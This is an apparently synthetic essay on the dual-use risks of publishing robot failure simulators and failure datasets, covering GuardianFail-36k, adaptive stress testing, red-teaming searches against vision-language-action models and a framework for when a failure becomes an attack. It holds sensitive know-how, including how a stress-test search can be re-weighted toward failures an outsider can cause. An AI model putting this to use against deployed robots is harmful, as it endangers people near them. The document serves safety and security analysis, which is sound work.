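# Dual-Use Risks of Releasing Failure-Mode Simulators and Datasets for Robots

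## Failure simulators, failure datasets and the question of release

A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a robot does the wrong thing, such as missing a grasp or not braking for an obstacle. Roboticists study failure modes with failure simulators and failure datasets. A failure simulator is software that models a robot and its surroundings and searches for or replays the conditions under which the robot fails. A failure dataset is a collection of recorded or generated failures, usually containing video, sensor readings and the robot's actions, labeled with what went wrong. Both help engineers find and fix problems before a robot reaches its users, and researchers often publish them so that other laboratories can build on the work. Publication also makes them available to anyone who wants to make a robot fail on purpose. Such material is usually called dual-use, meaning that it was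 made for a beneficial purpose but can also be used for harm its makers did not intend.

### What three readers could learn from one release

*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) introduces GuardianFail-36k, a failure dataset with a little over 36,000 examples. The team built it from successful runs of simulated and real robot arms by altering the robot's plan, its movements or the accompanying instruction. In some of the failures, the plan leaves out a step or puts the steps in the wrong order. In others, the gripper reaches the object but does not close, or closes in the wrong place, or picks up the wrong object. The dataset also includes a matching share of successes so that a model can learn to tell them from failures. The data, code and trained models are public.

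A manufacturer could use the set to build a checker, as Pacaud and colleagues did. Their model, also called Guardian, compares images from before and after each step and classifies the step as a success or a failure. If it flags a failure, the robot replans or tries again. On ten simulated tasks, the checker raised the average success rate from 45% to 54%. On a real arm putting food into a box, successes rose from 15 in 20 attempts to 18. The gain was much larger when people interfered during the task by moving objects or swapping in the wrong ones, with successes rising from 4 in 20 to 15. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but the two other tasks in the trial showed the same pattern.

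Pacaud and colleagues tested whether manufactured failures resemble the ones robots produce by themselves. They ran an existing robot controller on 92 simulated tasks, sorted its failures by hand and found a similar mix of types. A checker trained only on the simulated failures transferred poorly to recordings of real robots, but adding the real-robot data to its training fixed much of this.

The dataset would be less useful to an attacker. Most of the failures in it begin inside the robot, and knowing that a gripper sometimes fails to close doesn't tell an attacker how to keep it open. The interference trials are closer to an attack, since a bystander can move an object while the arm is reaching for it, but an attacker could think of that without the dataset. The public checker may be more useful. On one set of real-arm recordings it judged 77% of the executed steps correctly, and Pacaud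 and colleagues show a case in which it accepted a grasp that had missed the plate. Someone with a copy could look for other failures that it accepts, and a workshop relying on the same checker would get no alarm when those failures occurred. This is conjecture, since the people in the interference trials were moving objects, not trying to fool the checker.

Researchers want much more failure data. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, observe that robotics groups mostly collect and release successful demonstrations, and they argue for recording failures and rare events as well. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of training data for robot arms, also says there is too little failure data, and recommends that future datasets record the moments before each failure, its onset, its cause and the robot's recovery. These details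 would help engineers a great deal, but they would probably help attackers too. A label reading "object slipped" is of little use for sabotage, but a record of what made the object slip might be useful.

### Failures, vulnerabilities, safety and security

Engineers use "failure" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows an international standard in which a system fails when it can no longer perform a required function, or cannot perform it within specified limits. Usage of "error" and "fault" is less settled. In Khlaaf's account, an error appears as a fault in the software, and the fault then causes a failure. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of failures by a medical robot, the fault comes first and the error is the resulting internal state, such as a wrong estimate of the robot's own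 position. Both sequences end in a failure, such as the robot bumping into a wall, so the disagreement does not affect the question of release.

A failure mode is a type of failure that recurs. *RoboFAC* (2025) sorts robot-arm failures into errors of task planning, motion planning and execution, and reports that the same types occur consistently across tasks. Khlaaf explains that hardware parts often break at random, so engineers can work with average failure rates, whereas software failures are systematic. Each has a definite cause and can recur until a change to the design, or something equally basic, removes that cause. Learned models are less predictable than ordinary software, but the same conditions still tend to produce the same failure. An engineer can therefore reproduce a failure to fix it, and someone else can reproduce it to cause harm.

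A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit on purpose, so a failure mode becomes a vulnerability only if an outsider can cause it. For example, a robot arm that drops a box whenever its motor overheats has a failure mode, but not a vulnerability unless someone finds a way to overheat the motor.

Safety work deals with unintended harm, and security work with intentional harm. Khlaaf instead defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing people and conditions in the surroundings from harming the system. In robots the two overlap, because an attack on the machine can harm people nearby. Sinha and colleagues point out that an attack on an AI model without a body typically produces toxic text or misleading images, whereas an attack on a robot can cause property damage or injury.

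Research on robot failures is dual-use because the same failure can be used to improve a robot or to attack it. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot arm fail. The researchers 3D-printed two altered versions of a plug and had a real arm try to insert each one 40 times. The arm inserted the normal plug in 90% of attempts, the first altered plug in 22.5% and the second in 55%. After retraining in simulation on the altered shapes, it inserted the first in 90% of attempts and the second in 82.5%.

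An odd-shaped plug might reach that arm because a mould has worn down, which is a safety problem, or because someone slipped it into the parts bin, which is a security problem. The test and the retraining are the same either way. A saboteur with access to the parts bin could bend a plug without running a search, but a search can find an altered plug that looks like an ordinary one.

### Four kinds of material that people run together

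Discussions of "robot failure data" can conflate datasets of ordinary failures, tools that search for failures, research code for attacks, and records of software vulnerabilities. These resources differ in what they offer an attacker.

Datasets of ordinary failures, such as GuardianFail-36k, record individual incidents in which a particular arm made a particular mistake on a particular task. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), which tests whether robot-arm models can recover from failures, also includes the history leading up to each failure and expert demonstrations of the recovery. None of these failures requires an adversary, and much of the data describes events that no outsider could cause.

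A search tool finds conditions under which a robot fails, and its user can choose which robot to test. The tool built by Goel and colleagues treats the robot's controller as a black box, so it can run the controller without access to its internals. It still needs a working copy of the controller and a simulator that models the task well, which a manufacturer has and an outsider may not. Goel and colleagues have put their code online. Their list of limitations covers the quality of the 3D models, the fidelity of the simulator and the tool's inability to explain why a given shape causes a failure, but not misuse.

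Researchers who study attacks on robots assume an adversary from the start. Sinha and colleagues divide the field into misuse of a robot's existing abilities, for instance through instructions worded to get around its restrictions, and attacks on the underlying technology, such as false sensor input, tampered training data or a hijacked link to the remote computer that runs the robot's model. One target is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers often build a VLA on a large language model made by someone else. Sinha and colleagues warn that the VLA can inherit hidden flaws from that model, whose training data the roboticists often cannot fully inspect. Code from this kind of research shows an input that an outsider could supply, and usually how often it worked.

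Vulnerability records are the most specific of the four. The security firm Alias Robotics opened a public catalogue of robot flaws, which lists general weaknesses separately from vulnerabilities. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* counted more than 280 flaws at the time of writing. A later entry, also listed in the international numbering system for software flaws as *CVE-2020-10270* (2020), concerns login details written permanently into the control dashboard of a mobile robot. Such a record identifies a product and a way to break into it. It also points to a remedy, because the maker can often issue a patch, an update that removes a flaw from products already in use. Goel and colleagues' remedy for the odd-shaped plugs was to retrain the model, which is a less tidy repair.

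The boundary between robot failures and security vulnerabilities is shifting. In August 2026, VicOne, a company that sells security software for vehicles and robots, released a free add-on for NVIDIA's robot simulator. According to The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026), developers can load a model of their own robot and watch how selected attack scenarios change its behaviour. The company says it drew the scenarios partly from a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference, where 16 teams recorded 25 successful solves. The add-on is a failure simulator that contains attacks, and VicOne offers it as a defensive tool. VicOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also invites reports about robots' perception and decision-making and about simulation platforms, as well as software and firmware. Under this policy, a way of making a robot misread what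 it sees could count as a vulnerability even if no password or line of code is at fault.

Most of the evidence about misuse concerns attack code and vulnerability records, and it does not automatically apply to failure datasets and search tools. A built-in password works on every unit that has it, whereas a missed grasp in a dataset may depend on one controller, one camera angle and one particular cup. Anyone who claims that a failure dataset helps attackers has to argue that an outsider could create the recorded conditions and that the failure would occur on a robot somebody wants to attack. This argument is easier to make for a search tool, because its output is a set of conditions that lead to failure, and an outsider could arrange some of them, such as the shape of a plug.

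### Robotics has little guidance on what to publish

Roboticists have little guidance on whether to release such material. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, compare robotics with nuclear and biological research, where regulations cover who may do certain work, where they may do it and whether they may publish it. Biology also has informal checks. They report that the preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for material that poses a biosecurity or health risk.

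Robotics has no regulation of its own on releasing dual-use research, and little guidance. Righetti and Boulanin point out that arXiv, where roboticists post their papers, does not screen for dual-use risks, that roboticists have no incentive to assess these risks before they upload code or present at a conference, and that most engineering students never hear the subject discussed. Their proposed remedy includes a risk matrix and several forms of partial release.

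Some guidance on misuse exists, but not much. The European Commission publishes a self-assessment guide that covers misuse of technology in general, though Righetti and Boulanin find such guides too high-level for roboticists and not widely known among them. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors whether they have discussed the possible harms of their work. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which describes a system that generates hostile traffic scenarios for testing self-driving software, answers that question by naming misuse and false confidence as risks. It proposes checking that the scenarios are feasible and realistic, and reporting the strength of the attacks separately from how well the driving software copes. These are sensible safeguards against false confidence, but they do much less about misuse, because a realism check removes only scenarios that could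 not happen on a road.

Righetti and Boulanin are mainly worried about people turning robots into weapons. Their examples are Ukrainian drone makers who use open-source flight software in attack drones and armed groups such as the Islamic State that have adapted commercial drones. In a shorter version for engineers in IEEE Spectrum, they argue that misuse of open robotics research is more likely to cause harm than misuse of nuclear or biological research, because building a crude robotic weapon takes far fewer resources. This argument doesn't address how bad the worst case would be, and it has limited bearing on failure data, which doesn't help anyone build a drone.

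In the longer article's one short passage on attacks on robots, Righetti and Boulanin attribute the risk to open-source developers' neglect of security "rather than a dual-use problem". This makes sense for badly secured code, the case they have in mind, but less so when the published material is itself a guide to how robots fail. They define dual-use broadly, as having a good primary purpose and a potentially harmful use that the developers did not intend. A failure dataset that a saboteur could use meets that definition. So their view that guidance is missing also applies to failure research, even though they were writing about weapons.

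Two questions remain for anyone deciding whether to publish failure simulators and failure datasets: whether releasing them makes attacks on robots easier, and whether concealing them leaves people safer. Even if release makes attacks easier, concealment may not make people safer. A release might help an attacker a little and help the people who repair robots a great deal. A failure mode also remains in the robots when its discoverers keep it secret, and an attacker may find it independently.

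## How failure simulators and failure datasets are built

An attacker's chance of finding a robot's failures independently depends on what the search requires. Searching in simulation requires a working model of the robot, a model of its surroundings and a program that looks for failures, while learning from data requires recordings of failures. A release can supply any of these, and some reveal much more about a particular robot than others.

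### Three tasks for a failure simulator

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews methods for testing cars, aircraft and robots in simulation. Each test involves a system (such as a car's control software), the environment it operates in, and a safety property, which is a rule the system must not break, such as never hitting a pedestrian. The tester can change only the disturbances, which are the parts of the simulation that the system does not control, such as wind, sensor noise or the pedestrian's path. If x is the whole sequence of disturbances in one run, then f(x) is the resulting course of events, and the run is a failure if f(x) breaks the rule.

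Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

- Falsification means finding any x for which f(x) breaks the rule.
- Most-likely failure analysis means finding, among all the sequences x that lead to a failure, the one with the highest probability p(x).
- Failure probability estimation means calculating how often the system would fail if disturbances occurred as often as they do in reality. The result is the average, over runs drawn according to p(x), of a quantity that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

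Falsification would usually be enough for an attacker, because someone who plans to create the conditions deliberately doesn't need to know how often they arise by chance. A published failure probability is a single number and would hardly help. Engineers do need the probabilities to decide which failures to fix first and, as Corso and colleagues point out, to get a system certified.

The survey covers methods that treat the system as a black box, either because its internals are hidden or because they are too complicated to reason about. A neural network with millions of parameters can be a black box even to the people who trained it. Formal verification instead works from a full mathematical description of the system and can prove that no failure exists, but it often cannot handle large systems. If a black-box search finds no failure, running more simulations can make testers more confident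 that none exists but cannot prove it.

Trying disturbances at random takes too long when failures are rare. Testers therefore guide the search with a cost function that measures how close each run came to breaking the rule. For collisions, the usual measure is the miss distance, the gap between two vehicles at their closest point. Testers can also add terms that keep the search realistic. Corso and colleagues cite work by Qin and others that penalises disturbances for violating a set of constraints, such as traffic laws for the other cars in a driving simulation.

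### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a method for finding the most likely failure, rather than listing every possible one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) notes that almost any vehicle will fail if circumstances are bad enough. For example, no driving software can prevent a crash when an oncoming car swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. A long list of such events is of little use to engineers.

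The testers first build a simulator of the system and its surroundings that advances in short time steps. They specify the disturbances and a probability density p(x|s), which describes how likely disturbance x is in simulation state s. These densities can come from experts or data. The testers also define what counts as a failure and choose a miss distance d for runs that end without one.

A search program then acts as the adversary. At every time step it picks a disturbance, the simulator works out what the surroundings and the system do next, and the program receives a reward:

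- log p(x|s) at each step before the run ends;
- a fixed amount R_E, which is zero or positive, if the run ends in a failure;
- −d if the run ends without a failure.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total over a run reflects how likely the whole sequence was. Suppose one crash requires three ordinary disturbances, each with a probability of 0.5, and another requires two with a probability of 0.9 and a rare one with a probability of 0.01. The first sequence scores about −2.1 and the second about −4.8, so the search ranks the first crash higher.

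The distance penalty matters most before the program has found any failure. A narrow miss scores better than a run in which the vehicles stayed far apart, which guides the search toward a failure. If the gap between R_E and the penalties is wide enough, reaching a failure takes priority over everything else. After finding one, the program searches only for more likely routes to failure. A scrape and a fatal crash would both earn R_E, so it does not search for worse failures, although an attacker would probably care about the difference in severity.

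Any standard reinforcement learning method, in which a program learns by trial which choices earn the most reward, can run the search. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play board games. The program builds a tree of disturbance sequences. From each new branch, it plays out the rest of the run with random disturbances and records the reward. It returns more often to branches that have scored well, but also gives a bonus to branches it has rarely tried, so it doesn't settle on one branch too early.

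The method needs only three functions from the simulator, according to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020). One resets the simulation, one advances it by a step and returns the probability of that step, and one reports whether the run is over. In the paper's driving example, a car approaches a crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second from 35 metres away while a single pedestrian starts to cross. The search controls the pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. Koren and colleagues use a slightly different reward, with zero for a collision and a large penalty for ending without one, but it ranks runs in the same way. They note that AST needs accurate models of everyone in the scene and can get stuck on a fairly likely failure while missing a more likely one.

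When a simulator does not let an outside program set the disturbances directly, Lee and colleagues have the search choose seeds for the simulator's random-number generator. Each seed determines which disturbance the simulator draws, so the same list of seeds always replays the same failure. Publishing the list without the simulator would reveal very little, since it is only a series of numbers.

AST treats the system as a black box, so it needs only a copy that runs. Keeping the source code secret therefore does not protect a company from this kind of search if an outsider can obtain the finished program. An outsider who has only watched the product from a distance would first have to build a model that behaves like it.

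Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which finds failures that one system has and another lacks. It runs two simulators with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline. The search gains R_E if the tested system fails and loses R_E if the baseline does. It is also rewarded for smaller miss distances in the tested system and larger ones in the baseline. A manufacturer can use this to check whether a software update has introduced a weakness. With the old version under test and the new one as the baseline, the same search would find failures that the update removed, which would still occur on machines that had not been updated.

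### The aircraft study behind the method

Lee and colleagues demonstrated AST on ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. The researchers were on the team validating ACAS X, and the FAA gave them prototypes as compiled programs whose internal state they could not see. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

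The search controlled how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. Once ACAS X issued an instruction, the simulated pilots obeyed it perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters among three. These figures are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to bring the aircraft together and the search then steered the pilots towards near collisions. Ordinary random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time on a laptop.

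In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot began a climb from below the other aircraft and flew towards it. Other failures required a pilot to manoeuvre aggressively against the instruction before obeying it, or to move suddenly towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Lee and colleagues judged these extremely rare, since pilots do not normally fly that way.

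The three-aircraft search exposed a design flaw. Aircraft with ACAS X exchange messages in pairs to agree which will climb and which will descend. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and all three would then follow the same instruction and gain no vertical separation. When the researchers reported this, the development team said it was a known problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. This makes the search slightly less useful to the developers, but it also shows that a search without access to the system's internals can find a real design flaw.

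The differential version started from 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best-scoring paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and they came from 10 of the encounters. When the researchers swapped the two systems, they found 39 near collisions that occurred only with TCAS, from 22 encounters. ACAS X also performed better in larger simulation studies at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where it reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters.

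The results went to the development team and contributed to the case for certification. RTCA, the relevant standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The simulator assumed perfect sensors and left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic before any instruction arrives.

Lee and colleagues published their search code as an open-source package, and their article describes and plots individual failures. A likely failure is not always one that an outsider can cause, and the plotted failures would be hard to reproduce on purpose because the outsider would have to be flying one of the aircraft.

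### Newer search tools for robot arms

Researchers still build failure searches for self-driving software, such as the traffic generator in *World Models as Adversaries*. Much of the recent work concerns robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models (VLAs), which often fail after small changes to a scene. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DEG, a tool that searches for such changes. It varies 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, camera and lamp in a simulated tabletop scene, and the colours of the background and reflections. The instruction to the robot stays the same. If a change would make the instruction no longer match the scene, for instance by moving a bowl away from the plate it is supposed to be next to, Q-DEG moves the objects just far enough to make it match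 again.

Q-DEG tries eight scenes at a time and runs the VLA four times in each to estimate how often it fails. It also records the activity in the network's last layer before it computes the robot's movements, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the model's "first impression" of the scene. The tool sorts scenes into a grid by this activity and looks for scenes with a high failure rate in every cell. Without the grid, a search might return the same failure repeatedly with slightly different lighting.

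A scene in which the VLA fails all four times scores zero, because Zhao and colleagues want to retrain the VLA on its own successes in difficult scenes, and a scene with no successes provides nothing to imitate. They report that, in simulation, this retraining made three VLAs more robust to unfamiliar hard scenes than either no retraining or retraining on scenes from two simpler searches. They report that it also helped the models transfer to a real robot. The scoring also affects what a release would contain, because it steers the search toward scenes at the edge of the robot's ability, whereas a saboteur would probably prefer scenes where the robot never succeeds.

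Q-DEG reads activity inside the network, so an outsider could run it on a VLA whose weights are public, but not on one that a company keeps on its own servers. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) does not need this access. It trains a small predictor on the results of earlier tests, using only the object's type, position and orientation. It then generates candidate scenes and scores each by its predicted chance of failure and its distance from scenes already tested. At first it mostly favours variety, but as results accumulate it gives more weight to predicted failure, up to 85% of the score.

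Kanwal and colleagues tested four VLAs on picking up one of seven objects, a task they chose because these models are good at it. One of them, GR00T-N1.6, succeeded 64.4% of the time on scenes from a comparison method and 34.7% of the time on scenes from FATE-VLA. The robot and the task were the same, so the choice of scenes accounts for the entire drop of nearly 30 percentage points. Kanwal and colleagues argue that failures tend to cluster in particular regions of the space of possible scenes, which random tests often miss. If they are right, clustering also helps attackers, because a scene arranged slightly wrong could still make the robot fail.

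The shape-changing search by Goel and colleagues, which produced the odd-shaped plugs, also worked on grasping and on objects with moving parts, and it found failures even when limited to small deformations. Its success depended on matching the search to the controller. The search did better against a controller that relied on readings of the plug's state when people chose which parts of the plug to deform, and better against one that relied on a 3D scan when a vision-language model chose. An attacker who didn't know what sensors a robot used would therefore have a harder time choosing how to search.

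Neither Q-DEG nor FATE-VLA considers how likely a scene is to occur, which is central to AST. This omission makes their results less useful for deciding which failures to fix first, but it doesn't hinder an attacker.

### Making failures out of successful recordings

Collecting real robot failures for a dataset is slow and sometimes dangerous, so Pacaud and colleagues created the failures in GuardianFail-36k by altering successful runs. In simulation, they ran scripted robots through 52 tasks, divided each run into steps, and corrupted one step chosen at random. They used a language model or a simple rule to introduce the planning mistakes.

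The recordings of real robots already showed the arm doing the task correctly, and image-editing models were too unreliable about physics to fake a convincing mistake. Pacaud and colleagues therefore created failures without changing the recorded movement. In some examples, they changed the instruction so that it no longer matched what the arm did. In others, they replaced the final image with the first one, so that nothing appeared to have happened.

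As a result, the real-robot part of the dataset, about two-fifths of the total, shows no real malfunctions. It is useful for training a checker to notice when an outcome doesn't match the instruction, but an attacker could learn nothing from it about what makes a real arm fail. The simulated part does show failed movements, but these come from altered robot commands.

Pacaud and colleagues measured how accurately a vision-language model detected failures before and after training on the dataset, using three sets of real recordings not used in training. Accuracy rose from 65% to 78% on the first set, from 73% to 83% on the second and from 75% to 85% on the third. Although the relabelled recordings contain no real failures, leaving them out of training lowered accuracy on the third set to 66%.

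In the food-packing trial with a real arm, Guardian raised successes under normal conditions from 15 in 20 without a checker to 18. The same model without training on failure data reduced them to 12, because it confused successes with failures and disrupted attempts that were going well, although it did help when people interfered with the task.

Two of the comparisons weaken the case. GPT-4o, a general commercial model not specially trained on robot failures, judged executed steps correctly 77% to 80% of the time on the same three sets, compared with 77% to 86% for Guardian, so a workshop without the dataset could still have had a fairly good checker. Pacaud and colleagues say that training on their data consistently improved other models, but one of these, I-Fail-Sense, got worse at spotting bad plans on one set, falling from 67% to 52%. That set had only 30 planning examples, so the drop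 may be noise.

### Letting the physics cause the failure

Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, objects to creating failures by editing labels and argues that a detector trained on such data learns to recognise the editing rule rather than real failures. Guardian's results on unseen real recordings suggest that this problem does not make the approach unworkable, but it could still affect particular kinds of failure.

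Bedi instead disturbs the scene and lets the simulator determine the outcome. Two simulated arms passed a cube from one to the other or inserted a peg, and the object's position, angle and friction varied slightly from run to run. For each task, Bedi kept 500 runs that passed a simple success check, which stood in for the robot's own. In 238 of the cube runs, the cube had actually fallen or ended up in the wrong place, and in 159 of the peg runs, the peg was not properly seated.

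A detector that used only the speeds of the arm's joints caught 97% of the false successes with the cube and 65% with the peg. A detector that used a camera image caught 99% and 94%. Bedi warns against taking the joint-speed figures at face value, because the speeds in successful and failed runs differed by about one part in a thousand. A simulator without noise can register that difference, but a real robot's sensors could not. The study covered only two tasks and one scripted controller, but in other simulators too, a failure that is easy to detect may go unnoticed on a real robot.

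This type of data is closer than Guardian's to what an attacker would want, because something outside the robot causes each failure and the dataset singles out the runs in which the check detected nothing. Bedi has also released the code that generates the runs. However, the check was Bedi's own stand-in, so the results do not show what any commercial robot would fail to detect.

### Transplanting real failures into new scenes

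*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) starts from real failures. The three NVIDIA researchers recorded a two-armed robot picking up reels of electronic components, handing them from one arm to the other and stacking them. Of 80 recordings, 45 went smoothly, 12 included a missed pickup, 13 a slip and 10 a drop during the handover. They used 66 for training.

They then fine-tuned a world model, a neural network that generates video of what a camera would see if the robot moved in a given way. To create a new failure, they took the arm movements from a failed recording (the donor) and inserted them into a successful one (the host). From the host's opening image and the altered movements, the world model generated a video of what would follow. In one example, the robot in the donor recording dropped a reel outside the bin, and the generated video shows the host's blue reel falling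 onto the table instead.

Transplanted movements do not always produce the intended failure, since a movement that misses a reel in one scene may catch it in another. Santhosh and colleagues therefore labelled each clip by what it showed rather than what they had intended. Of the 75 clips they selected from 108 attempts, 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one.

To measure the benefit, they trained a failure detector on the 66 real recordings alone, then on those recordings plus the 75 generated clips. They tested it on a separate session with 36 failures. Adding the clips raised the number of failures it caught from 28 to 33. It also raised average precision, which measures how well the detector ranks moments of failure above ordinary moments, from 0.41 to 0.51. The detector gave false alarms in 5 of 41 trouble-free recordings before the clips were added and in none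 afterwards.

Santhosh and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, for good reasons. The gain was a modest five detections out of 36. The detector without generated clips improved more, from 21 detections to 28, with no new recordings, when they trained on five ordinary moments for every moment of failure instead of one and gave the failures more weight. They also corrected some of the test labels and excluded some recordings after looking at false alarms, although they scored every version on the same final set. In a follow-up on three other tasks with two sizes of model, accuracy improved in five of the six combinations and did not change in the sixth. The largest gain was on a drawer task, from 84.4% to 97.0%.

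FailureGen and Guardian both provide evidence that failure data helps defenders, but Guardian provides better evidence for publishing it. In FailureGen, Santhosh and colleagues improved a detector for their own robot with their own recordings, which a manufacturer could do without publishing anything. In Guardian, Pacaud and colleagues improved detection on recordings from other laboratories, and their dataset usually helped models that other groups had built.

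### When a dataset becomes a simulator

The distinction between failure datasets and failure simulators is becoming less clear, because researchers now train simulators on recordings. *WorldLine* (Zheng, Li et al., 2026) describes a simulator trained first on more than 10,000 hours of robot video, then on over 2,000 hours of recordings that included the robot's movements. The training data included about 200 hours of failed attempts, because a model trained mostly on successes tends to predict success.

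WorldLine takes a first image and a series of movements and generates a video of the outcome. Zheng and colleagues had a second model watch these videos and judge whether the attempt would succeed. The second model was right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for videos from the strongest competing simulators. When a robot used WorldLine to choose among 32 possible courses of action, its success rate in a conventional simulator rose by up to 21.4 percentage points.

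An AST user needs a model of the robot and its surroundings, which has to be built by hand. A learned simulator gets much of that model from recordings, so a large failure dataset might one day help an outsider build a test bed for a robot without having its software. This looks difficult at present. WorldLine's verdicts are wrong about a quarter of the time, so anyone using it to find failures would still have to check the results on a real machine. It also predicts only the results of a robot's movements, and not which movements a particular product's software would produce.

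### What a release can contain

A release can contain several kinds of components, and a research group can publish some while withholding others. What a component reveals often depends on what is already public. Kanwal and colleagues released their results and the materials for repeating their study. One of the four models they tested, OpenVLA, is publicly available, so anyone can combine the search with the model it was aimed at. Lee and colleagues' package has no corresponding public model unless someone supplies one.

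The table uses "product" to mean a specific robot or controller that somebody has put into service.

| Component | What it contains | What it reveals about a particular product |
|---|---|---|
| Search code | The program that proposes disturbances and scores the results | Nothing by itself. With a running copy of the product, it can reveal failures that the publishers never looked for. |
| Robot model | The robot's dimensions and movements, and sometimes its control software or trained network | Usually the most. With the real control software, an outsider can test the product in private as often as they like. With only the dimensions, they learn how it moves but not how it decides. |
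| Disturbance model | The conditions that can vary, their ranges and their probabilities | Which conditions the makers tested, and so which they may have overlooked. Details of sensor noise may also show how good the sensors are. A model of general conditions, such as air traffic, reveals little. |
| Learned search policy | A trained program that picks conditions likely to cause a failure, or a predictor of where failures occur | A compact guide to the weak points of the version it was trained on. It saves an outsider the cost of the search, but may become outdated after an update. |
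| Trajectories | Step-by-step records of the conditions and the robot's responses | Specific failures and what led up to them. Records of outside conditions reveal more that an attacker could use than records of altered robot commands. A list of random seeds reveals almost nothing without the simulator. |
| Labels | The type, timing and sometimes the cause of each failure | Which failures are common and, if the labels include the robot's own verdict, which ones it fails to notice. Without the recordings, they give only a rough picture. |

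## What has to be true before a failure can be used as an attack

Much of what a release contains would be useless to an attacker, because knowing that a robot fails is only part of what an attack requires. Five conditions have to hold:

1. An outsider can bring the failure about without already controlling the robot or its software.
2. The outsider can do so at a chosen time.
3. The failure recurs when someone recreates the conditions.
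4. The failure exists on the deployed system, meaning the version of the robot that is actually in service.
5. The failure causes a harm that the attacker wants, or brings the attacker some gain.

How strictly each condition applies depends on the attacker. Someone with only one chance needs a failure that happens nearly every time, while someone who can try repeatedly can use a less reliable one. Timing matters less to someone who only wants to embarrass a manufacturer, since a breakdown on any day would achieve that.

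The hardest condition to check from outside is probably that the failure occurs on the deployed system. An outsider often has only a public model, an older version or a simulator, and has to hope that the failure transfers, meaning that it also occurs on the target. A failure can also disappear from the target. For example, after Goel and colleagues retrained their arm on the odd-shaped plugs, a saboteur would have gained little by slipping one into its parts bin.

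### A slipped grasp, a low sun and an object on a car

Suppose a robot arm drops a box. Whether an outsider could cause this depends on why the box slipped. If a worn motor weakened the grip, an outsider can't use that knowledge. If the box had a slick surface, anyone who supplies boxes could send more like it, although a supplier may not know when the arm will pick one up. Even a slick box may not slip every time, because a small change in the gripper's angle could be enough to hold it. Few people would gain anything from a dropped box, though a dropped vial in a hospital would be more serious.

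A camera blinded by low sun is a different case because an attacker cannot create the condition. An outsider can still look up when the sun will be low, and a robotaxi customer can choose a trip that heads towards it. Bringing the robot to the conditions would work almost as well as creating them, although clouds could prevent the failure from recurring. A vehicle that also carries radar or lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) might drive on without trouble, in which case the deployed system would not have the failure. If it did, the attacker would probably also need something to be in the vehicle's way at the right moment.

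A driverless car that stops when somebody places an object on it comes closest to meeting all five conditions. A stranger can trigger this whenever a car is within reach, and can test it on a car in service. If the car stops once, it will probably stop again. Whether the failure meets the fifth condition depends on the attacker's aim. A stationary car can block a street or trap a passenger, but stopping the car would not help someone who wanted it to hit a pedestrian.

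### A likely failure and one that somebody can cause

Safety engineers usually rank failures by how likely they are, but an attacker would rank them differently. In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot has two failures that end in the same collision, and each failure requires three independent events.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | Three sensor-noise events, each with a probability of 0.1 | Two ordinary events, each with a probability of 0.5, and an object in the way, with a probability of 0.0001 |
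| Probability by chance | 0.001 | 0.000025 |
| Probability when an attacker places the object | 0.001 | 0.25 |

Failure A is forty times as likely as failure B to happen by chance. If a company's robots make 10,000 trips a day, A will happen about ten times a day and B about once every four days, so the engineers should fix A first.

An attacker cannot affect A, because the noise arises inside the sensors. The ten daily collisions are little use to an attacker who cannot choose when or where they happen. But placing the object raises the probability of B from 0.000025 to 0.25, a ten-thousandfold increase, and makes B 250 times more likely than A. Four attempts would give the attacker about a 68% chance of at least one collision. If the two ordinary events are visible beforehand, such as a wet pavement and a nearby cyclist, the attacker can wait for both and then succeed nearly every time.

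The same search program can produce either ranking. Adaptive stress testing (AST) adds the logarithms of the probabilities, so A scores about −6.9 and B about −10.6, and the search ranks A higher. If someone changes only the object's probability in the disturbance model, setting it to 1, the logarithm of that probability becomes zero. B's score then rises to about −1.4, and the search ranks B higher.

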